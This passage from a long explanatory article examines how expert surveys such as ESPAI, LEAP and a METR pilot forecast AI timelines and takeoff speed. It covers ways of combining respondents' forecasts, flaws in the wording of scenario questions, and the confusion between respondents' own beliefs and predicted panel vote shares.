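Until researchers know which format better reflects what people believe, a survey should use both and publish the results separately. Comparisons over time are safer, as long as the wording and the mix of formats stay the same. The later of the two 2023 dates for tasks was 34 years away, still sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 results. When Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds using only the fixed-probabilities format, the shift towards earlier dates was statistically significant for both tasks (p = 0.0001) and occupations (p = 0.0052).

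### Combining people who disagree

Even if everyone understood the question perfectly, the analyst would still have to turn hundreds of different curves into one. Three invented respondents show how much the method matters. The table gives the probability that each assigns to a milestone by certain years:

| By the year | Dev | Elif | Finn | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 4% | 3% | 19% | 4% |
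| 2040 | 90% | 20% | 7% | 39% | 20% |
| 2050 | 100% | 38% | 12% | 50% | 38% |
| 2060 | 100% | 50% | 18% | 56% | 50% |
| 2080 | 100% | 80% | 27% | 69% | 80% |
| 2120 | 100% | 98% | 42% | 80% | 98% |

The date when these three people "expect" the milestone depends on how we combine their answers. Dev reaches even odds in 2030, Elif in 2060 and Finn in 2145, a little beyond the end of the table. The median of these dates is 2060. Averaging the dates gives 2078, because Finn's is so late. If we instead average the probabilities, as Grace and colleagues did, the group reaches 50% in 2050. Dev is certain by then, so Elif's and Finn's probabilities only have to add up to 50 points.

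The order reverses at higher probabilities. The median reaches 80% in 2080, but the average doesn't reach it until 2120, because Finn's doubts keep it down long after the other two are nearly sure. Adamczewski found that the median also started below the average and later overtook it in the real data, for tasks, occupations and all four specific jobs.

Averaging is unsuitable for summarizing respondents' dates because a few enormous answers can almost entirely determine the result. In the fixed-probabilities format, a few respondents entered such numbers, and the average time until a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

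The choice between averaging probabilities and taking the median is harder. Averaging makes sense for an outsider who has no idea which researcher to trust and so gives each an equal chance of being right. The median is closer to what readers imagine when they hear "the typical expert", and a few extreme answers can't move it far. Many forecasting specialists recommend another method, which converts the probabilities to odds (a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9) and takes their geometric mean. This method responds more strongly to extreme forecasts than ordinary averaging does. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%. If the second says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the result of the geometric method falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. But many ESPAI respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can force the result to 0% or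 100%, so Adamczewski couldn't use this method without first altering the extreme answers.

Sometimes no single curve describes the group well. Adamczewski found that one cluster of researchers put the probability of full automation by 2080 or 2100 near zero, and another put it near 100%. The average would be a view that few of them hold, and the median would depend on which cluster was slightly larger.

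A combined curve also mixes individual uncertainty with disagreement. It can span many decades because each person is unsure, or because each is fairly sure of a different date. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated the two for LEAP's questions and found that each accounts for roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts. The difference matters to planners because more evidence about AI might resolve individual uncertainty for all the experts at once, whereas resolving a disagreement between confident camps may require them to debate their assumptions.

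### What the reanalysis recommends

Adamczewski proposes four changes to the way AI Impacts analyses and presents ESPAI dates, and is unusually frank about how sure he is of each:

| Proposed change | Effect | His confidence that it's an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range of individual forecasts | High | Very high |
| Combine tasks and occupations into one result | High | Moderate |
| Use the median instead of the average | High | Very low |
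| Fit curves that pass through all three answers | Minimal | High |

The case for showing the range of individual forecasts is very strong. Earlier charts had a narrow band around the combined curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. A casual reader could easily mistake this band for the range of expert opinion, but it shows how precisely the survey measured the average. With more respondents it would shrink, even if they disagreed just as much. Adamczewski replaces it with a band that contains the middle half of individual forecasts. For automation by 2048, that band runs from a 1% to a 60% chance.

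Adamczewski shows that some of the curves fitted to individual respondents' answers were bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This happened partly because the original analysts treated a miss of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere. A forecaster who moves from 50% to 45% has barely changed their mind, but one who moves from 99% to 94% now thinks failure is six times as likely. He prefers a measure called log loss, which penalises misses near 0% and 100% more heavily. The correction hardly changes the combined result because most of the fits were already acceptable.

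He combined the questions about tasks and occupations because readers who were given the two results separately tended to cite only the earlier date, the one for tasks, when they cited one at all. Of 20 works he looked at that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations. With equal weight on each question, and with his other changes, the combined forecast is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

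He is right about the selective citation, but combining the answers creates other problems. If the warm-up questions misled people, the combined date still includes half of that error. If the two questions concern different events, 2073 is not a forecast for either one. The combined curve can also give a false impression of agreement. It takes 55 years to climb from 20% to 80%, whereas in his rerun of the original method, the curve for tasks alone took 79 years (2031 to 2110) and the curve for occupations took almost eight centuries (2051 to 2843). Adding the more sceptical group made the forecast look more certain because the median ignores how far out the extremes lie. Anyone who uses the combined curve should therefore show the band of individual forecasts with it.

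Instead of a single year, Adamczewski also advises quoting two years with their probabilities, such as "unlikely (20%) by 2048, but probably (80%) by 2103". This is good advice for any survey of this kind, and it adds only a few words to a headline.

### LEAP's question about AGI

In the spring 2026 round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked separately whether AGI would arrive and, if so, when. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

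This design avoids a problem with ESPAI's fitted curves, because people who think AGI may never come can say so directly. But the 50% figure for 2050 assumes that AGI will come eventually, so the overall chance by then is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, since 80% × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the published points of 50% (2050) and 75% (2065), which suggests a date of about 2057. The true crossing may come slightly sooner, because curves like this usually rise faster just after their midpoint than later.

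A panelist who gives AGI only a 40% chance of arriving before 2100 has no year this century by which they think it is as likely as not to arrive. They still give a year when answering the conditional question, which assumes that AGI will arrive, and that year counts as much towards the median of 2050 as anyone else's.

The figures of 40% and 2057 are approximate for another reason, which is that they multiply medians from separate questions. The middle person on one question needn't be the middle person on the other. Take three more invented panelists:

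| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | If so, chance by 2050 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Hugo | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Ines | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The medians of the two questions are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the panelists' overall chances is 27%. If Gita and Ines swapped their answers about timing, the overall chances would be 90%, 40% and 6%, and the median would be 40%. Multiplying the medians works when the people who think AGI is most likely also expect it soonest. That is probably the usual pattern, but an analyst who has the individual answers should multiply each person's two answers and then take the median.

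The question makes the panel's own majority the judge of whether AGI exists. This settles in advance who decides, but it adds a delay if panelists are slow to accept that AGI has arrived. The institute's report also defines AGI in two ways. The main text sets the bar at the level of a 90th-percentile professional and limits the cost. A footnote requires a system to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and mentions no cost limit. Beating the best person is harder than beating someone in the top tenth, so readers need to know which definition the panelists had in mind.

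ESPAI's 2047 and LEAP's 2057 aren't directly comparable, so the later date doesn't show that experts have grown more cautious since 2023. LEAP's milestone is, if anything, easier, because it leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person. But LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and its published dates are medians, while 2047 comes from averaged probabilities. ESPAI's raw medians for tasks were 20 and 40 years, or 2043 and 2063, and LEAP's 2057 falls between them.

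Forecasters give much earlier dates for narrower milestones. In the same LEAP round, panelists forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks in a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, a small forecasting team rather than a survey sample, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI systems alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

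The 2027 forecast covers one occupation, while LEAP's 2050 forecast for AGI covers every mainly non-physical one, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But anyone who accepts both has to explain why AI systems that outperform the best AI researchers would need more than twenty years to master other office work.

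## Asking people to weigh slow, moderate and rapid progress

A survey can set a date and ask how far AI will have progressed by then, instead of asking when AI will reach a milestone. LEAP and the economic effects survey both did this with written scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Respondents divided 100% among the three scenarios.

### What the scenarios describe

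Each scenario is several paragraphs long. This table condenses four of the areas they cover:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature as well as a capable PhD student, but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems | Speeds up work on solar cells or fusion parts, with improvements rather than revolutions | Shrinks years of research to months or days, and produces personalised cancer cures |
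| Software | Completes about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Completes almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform it |
| Writing | Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do those chores in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing while doing the dishes |

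The full texts contain many more examples. In the slow scenario, AI can also resolve most customer complaints and book a week's family holiday. In the moderate scenario, robo-taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, a single AI agent writes a prize-worthy novel, turns it into a film and negotiates both contracts, while other agents run the publishing company.

The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe what AI is able to do, whether or not people adopt it, so an AI bookkeeper would count even if no firm were willing to use it. The AI also has to be about as cheap and reliable as a human professional, which rules out a robot that breaks a plate in every load of dishes.

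Respondents had to judge the best overall match, because AI may advance quickly in some areas and slowly in others. Each scenario therefore stands for a range of outcomes. "Slow", for example, covers everything from complete stagnation to roughly midway between the slow and moderate descriptions. A person who gives the rapid scenario 14% means there's a 14% chance that by 2030 AI will look more like the rapid description than like the other two, not a 14% chance that prize-winning novels and robot plumbers will both have arrived.

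This rule also leaves respondents to decide how much each area matters. A software engineer and a roboticist might both expect that by 2030 AI will handle almost any five-day software job, but household robots will still need help with a dishwasher. The engineer might call this moderate progress, while the roboticist might call it slow.

### The weights people gave

In the economic effects survey, Karger and colleagues asked respondents which scenario a panel of experts would judge to be the best match. In a related question about the effect of a large government AI programme, they spelled out what this meant: the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice at the end of 2030. The average weights were:

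| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The economists' 61.4% for moderate or rapid progress is the sum of their last two figures. Every group considered the rapid scenario the least likely, and only the superforecasters considered slow progress more likely than moderate progress.

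Estimates varied far more within each group than between groups. About a quarter of economists gave slow progress a 17% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The AI experts were just as divided. Estimates for rapid progress were closer together. The middle half of economists gave it between 7% and 20%, and the middle half of superforecasters gave it between 5% and 15%. On average, economists considered slow and moderate progress about equally likely, but many individual economists strongly favoured one of them.

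These figures are averages, although forecasting researchers more often report medians. Murphy and colleagues explain that they averaged LEAP's scenario answers because if each person's answers add up to 100%, the averages do too. Medians often don't add up to 100%. In the economic effects survey, the AI experts' median answers were 30% for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 15% for rapid, a total of only 95%. The choice matters most for the rapid scenario, where the economists' median answer was 10%, compared with an average of 14%.

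### Beliefs, verdicts and vote shares

LEAP's panelists had answered a similar question in the summer of 2025, with an important difference in wording. Murphy and colleagues asked them "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". On average, experts answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The report, published that November, presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress.

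*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised this presentation. A pseudonymous writer on the same forum, titotal, then analysed the problem in detail. Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

- **Belief:** the probability that progress will be rapid.
- **Panel verdict:** the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice.
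- **Vote share:** the percentage of panelists who will choose "rapid".

A belief and a panel verdict differ whenever the panel might be wrong. In titotal's example, an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel is 90% likely to say "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% likely to say it if progress isn't. The panel can then reach that verdict in two ways:

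- Progress is rapid and the panel recognises it: 0.23 × 90% = 20.7%
- Progress isn't rapid but the panel says it is: 0.77 × 20% = 15.4%

Together these make 36%, much higher than her own 23%. There would be a gap even if the panel didn't lean towards "rapid". If she thought the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, her answer would be 28%. Errors that are equally likely in both directions pull answers towards 50%, so they raise the figure for anything a person considers unlikely.

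This also affects the economic effects survey, because the economists were asked to predict a panel's verdict. Their 61.4% is strictly a forecast of that verdict, and their 14.0% for rapid progress may be a little higher than the probability they'd give if asked for their own belief.

LEAP asked for a vote share, which adds a further complication. Suppose another expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. He expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. He trusts the panel's most common choice to be right either way, so he also sees a 23% chance that this choice will be "rapid". But the average vote share he expects for "rapid" is (0.23 × 80%) + (0.77 × 15%) = 30%, and the single most likely share is 15%.

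His best answer is 30% if the institute scores answers by squared error, and 15% if it scores them by absolute error. According to titotal, the institute uses squared error, but few people would work this out in the middle of a long questionnaire.

A reader also can't infer a probability from a vote share. Someone certain that the panel will split 28% "slow", 49% "moderate" and 23% "rapid" would give the same numbers as LEAP's average answers, while being sure that "moderate" will win. Someone else who expects a unanimous panel, and gives "rapid" a 23% chance of being its choice, could write the same three numbers. Bouchard compares this to an election forecast, where predicting that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning.

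She also imagines asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The true figure will almost certainly be near 0% or 100%, so she doesn't see how a respondent could express a 51% chance of an eruption. But a vote share works best in this case, because if the experts are sure to agree, the average share a person expects equals the probability they give to an eruption. The problem with LEAP's question is that experts are unlikely to agree on which of three long descriptions fits best.

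### Why the institute asked about a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute wants to find out which groups forecast accurately, but it can't score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless somebody decides whether progress was rapid. It therefore plans to have LEAP's panelists, or a similar group, vote on the scenarios in December 2030. In 2025, LEAP's panel was 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% industry staff and 10% economists.

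Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, defended this approach in the discussion under Bouchard's post. He accepted that some people find it unintuitive but said it lets the institute reward accurate answers. Karger also told titotal that asking experts to predict what their peers will say is useful because a stubborn expert might call progress rapid whatever happened.

These reasons justify asking about a panel, but not asking only about one. In the same round, Murphy and colleagues included Nate Silver's scale of technological impact, which they described as inherently subjective and don't plan to score. Instead, they offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations. They could have asked for people's own beliefs about the scenarios in the same way.

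By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to describe the 23% as a vote share. The data are still ambiguous, because we don't know which question people thought they were answering. One participating forecaster said in the discussion that he had misremembered the question as asking for the chance that each scenario would win the most votes. The instructions may have added to the confusion by telling respondents to select the scenario that best represented their own views.

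Karger told titotal that the problem had no large effect on the report's five main findings, since each rests on several pieces of evidence. That is a fair point, but many readers mainly want to know how likely rapid progress is, and the responses to this question seemed to show that.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem with vote shares in its spring 2026 question about AGI by asking for the probability of a majority verdict. People can give that probability without averaging over different possible votes.

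### Whether the slow scenario is slow enough

Bouchard's original complaint was that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, or AGI itself, so respondents had no option for a future in which AI fell well short of it. This could cause anchoring, in which a number or example that people see first pulls their own estimates towards it. A person who expected AI to stall might read about dishwasher-loading robots under the heading "slow progress" and decide that their own view was too pessimistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists anchoring among the known limitations of expert surveys.

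To show that the slow scenario was ambitious, Bouchard pointed to Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users tend to expect fast progress in AI. Its forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, more than a year after the scenario's deadline. The comparison is imperfect because the robots in the slow scenario can be slower than people, work only in some homes and need occasional help.

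Murphy replied that "best matching" already covers futures with less progress than the slow scenario, and that the panelists could understand this. A longer list would give a fuller picture but make the survey more tiring, which can lower answer quality. He said that other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes, and that he wouldn't use this one to judge extreme possibilities.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that if panelists had thought the slow scenario set a very high bar, they would have expected most of the panel to choose it. Their average answer was only 28%. He added that strong anchoring should make these answers inconsistent with people's answers to other questions, and he doubted that they were. He agreed that the institute could have offered an option for progress slower than all three scenarios.

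Bouchard objected that Tereick could have explained away any result. If panelists had expected 95% of the votes to go to "slow", he could have said that they had seen past the framing. She is right that answers to one version of a question can't show how people would have answered another version. Tereick's idea of comparing the answers with those to other questions is more promising, but nobody in the discussion did this in detail. Murphy said that the institute was testing the effects of framing within LEAP and would publish more about the tests.

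Even if nobody was anchored, the missing option makes the results less useful. The economists' 38.6% for slow progress combines the chance that AI will stall with the chance that it will become a capable assistant. A company deciding whether to retrain its staff would want to know how much of the 38.6% belongs to each.

The problem can also affect other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a LEAP round from May and June 2026, in which forecasters again had to consider specific scenarios of AI progress when answering many of the questions about risk. If they disagree about how much progress a scenario involves, their forecasts of its consequences will differ for that reason too.

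### The extinction question

Bouchard cited a 2023 survey by the same institute, on the chance of human extinction by 2100, to show that the form of a question can greatly affect the answers. When respondents gave their answer as a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they gave it as "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference.

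Murphy argued that this result shows how hard it is to measure very low probabilities. He considered this a different problem from framing, which he saw as mainly about how a question is phrased. Bouchard replied that she had meant the result only as an example of the broader point that the way a question is presented can bias the answers.

The result is relevant, but less so than the huge ratio makes it seem. A person who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance has to type 0.0001% in a percentage box, and many will type 1% instead. The lightning example may bias answers downward, so the lower median isn't necessarily more accurate. Neither problem is likely to matter much for a scenario that people give a 40% or 50% chance.

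The answer format could matter for people who think rapid progress is almost impossible. About a quarter of superforecasters in the economic effects survey gave the rapid scenario 5% or less. Even if they all meant zero, correcting their answers would lower the superforecasters' 12.6% average by at most about 1.25 percentage points. The extinction result is a good reason to test different formats, but it doesn't show that the average scenario weights are badly wrong.

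### How much of the slow scenario had come true by late 2026

Respondents also disagreed about what AI could already do. Murphy said some people thought AI had achieved the slow scenario by 2025. To them, "slow" meant almost no further progress by 2030, while Bouchard took it to mean a great deal of progress. The institute had tested versions of the question with a section on current capabilities, but Murphy noted that such additions make a survey more burdensome.

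By December 2026, AI had met the software part of the slow scenario, which requires it to complete only about half of eight-hour jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with 80% success. Those tasks are shorter than the scenario's, but the success rate is higher. By the end of the year, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People also routinely used AI to draft emails, collate news articles and review academic literature.

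In mathematics, AI had gone beyond the slow scenario, in which it rarely solves difficult problems and human-run labs make almost all the breakthroughs. By late 2026, AI systems had solved several problems that had been open for decades.

Other parts are harder to judge. Blind listening tests are needed to tell whether an AI song equals a major label's release, and "respectable" short stories are a matter of taste. The household robots are the most doubtful part. A robot that loads a dishwasher in a demonstration doesn't meet the scenario's conditions unless it is also reliable and cheap enough to run.

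Bouchard had put the chance of AI gaining capabilities like those in the slow scenario by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. That estimate now looks far too low for most of those capabilities, though perhaps not for the robotic ones. Her criticism of the survey's design doesn't depend on that forecast, because respondents who expected less progress needed a way to say so even if they were wrong.

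The meaning of the "slow progress" scenario has also changed with time. In 2025, many readers could see it as a real advance on the AI they knew, but in software and mathematics, AI can now do more than the scenario describes. Researchers who reuse the text should expect respondents to put less weight on "slow" for this reason alone, and should report how respondents judge current AI.

### A repaired set of questions

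To separate what people believe from what they expect a panel to say, titotal recommends asking about each directly. A repaired version could do this and add the missing option. For all three questions below, the options are "less than any of these scenarios", "slow", "moderate" and "rapid":

1. Which option best matches what AI can do today?
2. In your own judgement, what is the probability that each option will be the best match at the end of 2030?
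3. In December 2030, we will ask a panel of experts to choose the best match. What is the probability that each option will receive the most votes?

The answers to question 2 show what people believe, and the institute can score the answers to question 3. Two invented respondents show what the extra detail can reveal:

| Respondent and question | Less than any | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
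| Jun, own belief | 35% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Jun, panel verdict | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |
| Kofi, own belief | 5% | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| Kofi, panel verdict | 5% | 60% | 25% | 10% |

With only the three original options, Jun and Kofi would probably both give their own beliefs as 65% slow, 25% moderate and 10% rapid. The fourth option shows that Jun thinks AI may well stall, while Kofi thinks this is unlikely. Jun also thinks experts are too easily impressed, so he expects the panel's verdict to be more favourable than his own. A survey that asked only about the panel would make him look more optimistic than he is.

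A survey could also include titotal's suggested follow-up question: if progress turns out to be rapid in your judgement, what percentage of the panel will agree? This would measure trust in the panel directly, but it requires a separate answer for each scenario, which may be too much for a general survey.

The new option needs as clear a description as the others. "Less than any of these" could mean that AI has hardly improved, or that it matches the slow scenario in everything except household robots. A survey starting now would do better to describe what AI could do in December 2026 and make "little or no improvement on this" the lowest option. The slow scenario would then need rewriting so that it describes more than AI can already do.

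Adding an option can itself change answers, because people may give some weight to everything on a list. A split-sample test could measure the total effect by showing one random group the three original scenarios and another all four options. If the first group gave "slow" an average of 39% and the second gave "slow" and "less than any" a combined 55%, either the shorter list shifted answers towards faster progress or the longer one shifted them towards slower progress.

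A third group, shown the original scenarios plus an option for *more* progress than the rapid scenario, could help to separate these explanations. If this group's combined weight on the top two options were also about 16 points higher than the first group's weight on "rapid", people would seem to be responding mainly to the number of options at each end. If it were barely higher, Bouchard's explanation would look stronger.

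## Asking whether progress will suddenly speed up

"Rapid" progress can also mean a short interval between two levels of capability, no matter when AI reaches the first. AI researchers often call this interval the takeoff. A surveyor might ask how long AI would need to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them, whether it first matches them in 2030 or in 2060.

Two invented forecasters show how an early date can go with a slow transition, and a late date with a fast one:

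| | AI matches typical professionals | AI far surpasses all professionals | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 2030 | 2055 | 25 years |
| Mateo | 2060 | 2061 | 1 year |

A survey that asked only when AI will match professionals would class Lena as expecting rapid change and Mateo as expecting slow change, while a question about the interval would reverse the two. The difference also matters for policy. If Lena is right, AI arrives soon, but lawmakers then have 25 years to notice and correct their mistakes. They have more than 30 years to prepare if Mateo is right, but then barely enough time to pass a law.

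### Two years or thirty

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. (ESPAI later used the same term more strictly, for AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people.) Assuming that such AI would exist at some point, respondents estimated the probability that, within 2 years and within 30 years of its arrival, there would be AI that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

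The overall medians were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty, but the groups differed a good deal:

| Group | Responses | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |

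The 75% depends heavily on who replied. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the AGI conferences, and 65% of the people there answered, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. Conference attendees therefore made up 42% of the sample. Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI, but the typical most-cited author gave that only an even chance.

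ESPAI has included three questions about acceleration since 2016. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives their exact wording. Each respondent saw only one of them. Two of the questions kept the periods of 2 and 30 years, this time counted from the arrival of AI that can do every task. One was about AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions, and the other about a dramatic rise in the rate of global technological improvement, "e.g. by a factor of ten". Grace and colleagues list the median answers:

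| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Technology improving dramatically faster within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Technology improving dramatically faster within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |

These medians barely changed in seven years. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, so researchers expected human-level AI sooner but did not expect it to be overtaken more suddenly. The medians may hide some smaller shifts, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can stay at 10% or 20% while many individual answers change. Those answers varied widely. For the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports an interquartile range of 1% to 25% for vastly better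 AI within two years, and 5% to 50% for explosive technological improvement.

Researchers gave faster technology a higher chance than vastly better AI over both periods. That is reasonable, since a million cheap copies of an ordinary scientist could speed up research without any of them being much cleverer than a person. However, AI Impacts also counted AI as "vastly better" if it was vastly cheaper, which respondents may have overlooked.

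The choice of 2 and 30 years also leaves a large gap. Someone who answers 20% for within 2 years and 80% for within 30 has put 60% of their probability on the 28 years in between, and we can't tell whether they expect the transition to take three years or twenty-nine.

The third ESPAI question presents the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast in under five years. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. Of the 299 who answered in 2023, 29% chose a range above 60%, 24% chose "about even chance" and 47% chose a range of 40% or below.

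Grace and colleagues report that a majority gave at least about even odds that progress *will* become that much faster within five years of human-level AI. That goes beyond the question, because a respondent can accept that a feedback loop could speed up progress this much while doubting that it will. The 53% majority also depends on counting people who gave about even odds, and 71% gave about even odds or less. Some respondents may also be persuaded as they read a questionnaire that presents only the argument for an intelligence explosion. To test this, researchers could split the sample and give half the respondents the best counterargument too.

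### Which test results would change a forecast

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute piloted a more precise question with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked about the speed of progress, measured in "effective compute", which combines increases in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge whether two models perform equally well by comparing their economic value.

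The participants forecast whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR calls this a threefold acceleration, which means cubing the yearly growth factor rather than tripling it. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have grown a millionfold in total, and matching that in two years would take growth of a thousandfold a year.

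Because the question has a 2029 deadline, the answers depend on how soon people expect the transition as well as how sudden they expect it to be. Mateo, who expects an extremely sudden transition in 2060, would have to answer close to 0%.

The median expert gave a 20% chance of threefold acceleration, and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then repeated the forecast on the assumption that AI had achieved certain results by 2027:

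- **AI beats human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month.** The medians became 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.
- **AI scores above humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day.** Neither group treated this as very informative, since many participants already expected it.
- **A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers.** The experts now thought threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

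METR concludes that success on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. The gap does shrink, from 12 percentage points to 2.5, but almost entirely because the superforecasters moved. Oddly, the experts' forecast rose only from 20% to 20.5%. If one person gave those two answers and thought AI had an even chance of passing the month-long test, their forecast if it failed would have to be 19.5%, so that the two forecasts average to 20%. They would then learn almost nothing about acceleration from the result. Another possibility is that the experts were already nearly sure AI would pass. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask respondents how likely each test result is and examine each person's answers together.

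Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about the consequences. Participants estimated the chance of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four events, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. In their written explanations, experts generally took threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on this. The groups were therefore partly imagining different scenarios, even though the condition was carefully defined.

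With eight experts, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person can change it a lot. If the answers were 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the median would be 20%. Replacing the person who said 15% with someone who said 45% would raise it to 32.5%. Even if the original eight were a random sample, a 93% confidence interval for the median in the wider population would run from 5% to 60%, the second-lowest and second-highest answers.

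The participants weren't a random sample either, and METR warns that they don't represent AI experts in general. A pilot this small can't measure what share of the field expects acceleration, but it can still show whether people understand a question and which conditions change their minds, because each participant serves as their own comparison.

### What LEAP's panelists expected

The Forecasting Research Institute returned to the subject with a much larger panel. It designed the LEAP round of November and December 2025 around the idea that AI could cause an explosion of capabilities by improving AI development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* highlights several indicators that such an explosion might affect:

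| | Starting figure | Median expert's forecast for the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million (2025) | $20 million |
| Capacity of very large data centres | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts |

These forecasts look like continued growth rather than an explosion. The first works out at about 7% a year, and the second is within the range the International Energy Agency had projected. But a median can't show a less-than-even chance of dramatic change. A panelist who gives runaway progress a 20% chance, and otherwise expects business as usual, will still have an unremarkable median forecast. A report can show that 20% only if it includes the upper end of each person's forecast, such as the value they give a 10% chance of exceeding.

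The panelists also forecast the best AI score on the hard section of a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. This suggests that experts underestimated progress on the benchmark, but not necessarily that progress accelerated. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them.

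In spring 2026, LEAP's panelists gave dates for AGI and for the rapid scenario, but a date for one milestone doesn't show the time between milestones. Two other answers from that round come closer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what length of software task AI would manage with 80% success by the end of 2026, and when it would manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate. The length was 1.5 hours in April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December and eight hours by 2030.

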